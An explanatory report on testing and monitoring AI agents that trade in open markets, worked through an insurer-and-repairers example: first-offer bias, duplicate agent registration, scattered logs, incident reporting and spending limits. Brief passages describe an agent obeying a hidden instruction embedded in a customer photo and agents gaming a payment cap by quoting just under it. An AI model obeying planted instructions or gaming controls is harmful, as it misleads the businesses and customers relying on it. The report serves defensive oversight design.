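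Assistants also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave fast businesses a large advantage. Bansal and colleagues report that this advantage was 10- to 30-fold with every model, but one of their results is smaller. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. An insurer could check for this bias by running the same repair jobs twice and delaying the cheapest quote by a minute the second time.

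Bansal and colleagues argue that testing the whole market is essential. A tester could find the preference for early offers by giving one assistant three offers, but would need to test the whole market to measure how much this preference harms customers as a group. The researchers also warn that businesses might start competing on speed instead of quality. They didn't observe this, since their agents had no need to learn from earlier transactions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may choose differently.

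### Agents that join and leave

Existing security tests have a similar limit. None of the 44 evaluation works that Yang and colleagues audited shows what happens when agents from independent organisations join during a run. Forty-two fixed the system's membership in advance, and the other two let agents create a limited number of helpers, all under one administrator.

Some safeguards depend on how many agents one party can register. Suppose the insurer collects five quotes for each roof and treats the middle one as the fair price. Two dishonest repairers can't push that price above the highest honest quote, but three can set it. If one repairer can register three agents under different names, a test with five known firms would overstate the protection. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a warning, because security researchers could link more than 1.5 million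 agents there to about 17,000 people.

Yang and colleagues want tests that follow agents from discovery and admission to removal. The insurer could register one stand-in repairer three times and see whether its identity checks detect the duplicates. It could then expel the repairer and try to book a job with the repairer's old credentials.

### What monitoring adds

Monitoring shows how the insurer's agents behave with the real repairers and assistants. It works best alongside a fixed test. If the agents keep scoring 95% on the same hundred claims each week while live errors rise from 5% to 9%, the cause is probably a change in the incoming claims or in the other agents. Reid and colleagues recommend such an internal baseline because a benchmark can go out of date even if the agent stays the same. In their example, a booking agent passes its test in a market with a few competitors, then faces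 dozens six months later.

NIST AI 800-4 sets out the difficulties. For this document, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They record the problems that practitioners and researchers raise, without measuring how often each one causes harm. Several get worse when agents belong to different organisations:

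- Developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information.
- Logs are scattered across systems, and delays in communication make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same moment.
- Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent.
- Vendors release new features faster than their customers can work out how to monitor them.

Even good monitoring detects an action only after it has happened. If a roofer's agent orders the wrong roof to be stripped, an alert an hour later may come too late to prevent the damage. Reid and colleagues suggest a waiting period before a transaction becomes final. The insurer could hold large bookings for a day, but a customer with a leaking roof would object to the delay.

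Some harm is also invisible to each participant alone. An assistant might claim for the same freezer from three insurers, each of which sees one valid claim. The insurers could discover the fraud only by comparing records. Reid and colleagues point to a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Insurers could try something similar, though they would miss claims made to any company that didn't take part.

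### Terms between organisations

Contracts can make more of the system visible to testers. Three terms would be especially useful, but their value depends on who can enforce them.

| Term | Who can act under a shared agreement | Who can act in an open environment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | Each firm reports, and the insurer or platform warns the others | Firms that volunteer, or a regulator with the power to require reports |
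| Notice of model changes | The repairer gives notice, and the insurer retests or pauses the connection | The other agent's owner, if it chooses to |
| Audit rights | The insurer or an agreed auditor inspects the records | Usually nobody without a legal order |

Incident reports are most useful if they include near misses. Public databases mostly record harm that has already become public, as Reid and colleagues note, so they leave out many failures that companies catch internally. If one roofer's agent obeys a hidden instruction in a customer's photograph but a manager stops the job, the other repairers should hear about it. Rao and colleagues found that companies have little incentive to volunteer such information, and that existing incident databases each use their own criteria. The organisations could agree on one definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting it.

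When a repairer gives notice of a model change, the insurer knows that an earlier joint test may no longer apply. The repairer can give notice only if its vendor tells it about the change, so its contract with the vendor needs a matching term. With 40 repairers each changing models twice a year, the insurer would receive about 80 notices. It could run the conformance test after each notice and save the shared sandbox for changes that affect pricing or permission to start work.

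An audit helps to establish what went wrong. Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions and add them to a shared log that reveals tampering. A signature commits the organisation to its account, though it doesn't prove that the action took place. If the roofer signed a record that the insurer approved the job and the insurer signed a conflicting record, the auditor at least knows which handoff to examine.

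### Limits on agents or tests of the environment

One response to this uncertainty is to limit what each agent can do and worry less about the others. Reid and colleagues describe this approach, which gives agents narrow goals, few tools and strict controls, as one of two for open environments. A payment system that blocks any repair payment above $2,000 will do so whether the quote comes from an honest roofer, a confused one or a criminal. The insurer can test that limit by itself, without a realistic copy of the market. But the agent is less useful, since someone else must handle every repair above $2,000.

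Bansal and colleagues' case for testing the whole market is stronger when the harm comes from many actions that are each permitted. Suppose a fair repair costs $1,600 and the repairers' agents gradually learn to quote just under $2,000. Every payment is within the limit, but at 50 repairs a day the insurer overpays by nearly $20,000 daily. A lower limit would also block genuine repairs that cost more, and a daily spending limit could block valid claims after a storm.

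If one insurer cuts its premium slightly, thousands of customers' assistants might switch to it at once. It might then raise the premium to cope with the demand, and they would all leave again. Reid and colleagues describe this cycle as a risk and suggest delays and automatic pauses that apply across the market. One insurer could limit how many new customers it accepts in a day, but that wouldn't stop the assistants from moving on to the next company.

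The choice therefore depends on whether the insurer can prevent the harm by blocking an action by one of its own agents. If it can, a hard limit is cheaper and more reliable than a simulation. If the harm depends on how other agents respond, the insurer needs to test the agents together, and a simulation is only as accurate as the insurer's assumptions about those responses. The insurer can check these assumptions in a joint test with repairers under contract, but not with unknown assistants, so it should give its agents less authority when they deal with unknown assistants, even if they did well in the simulation.
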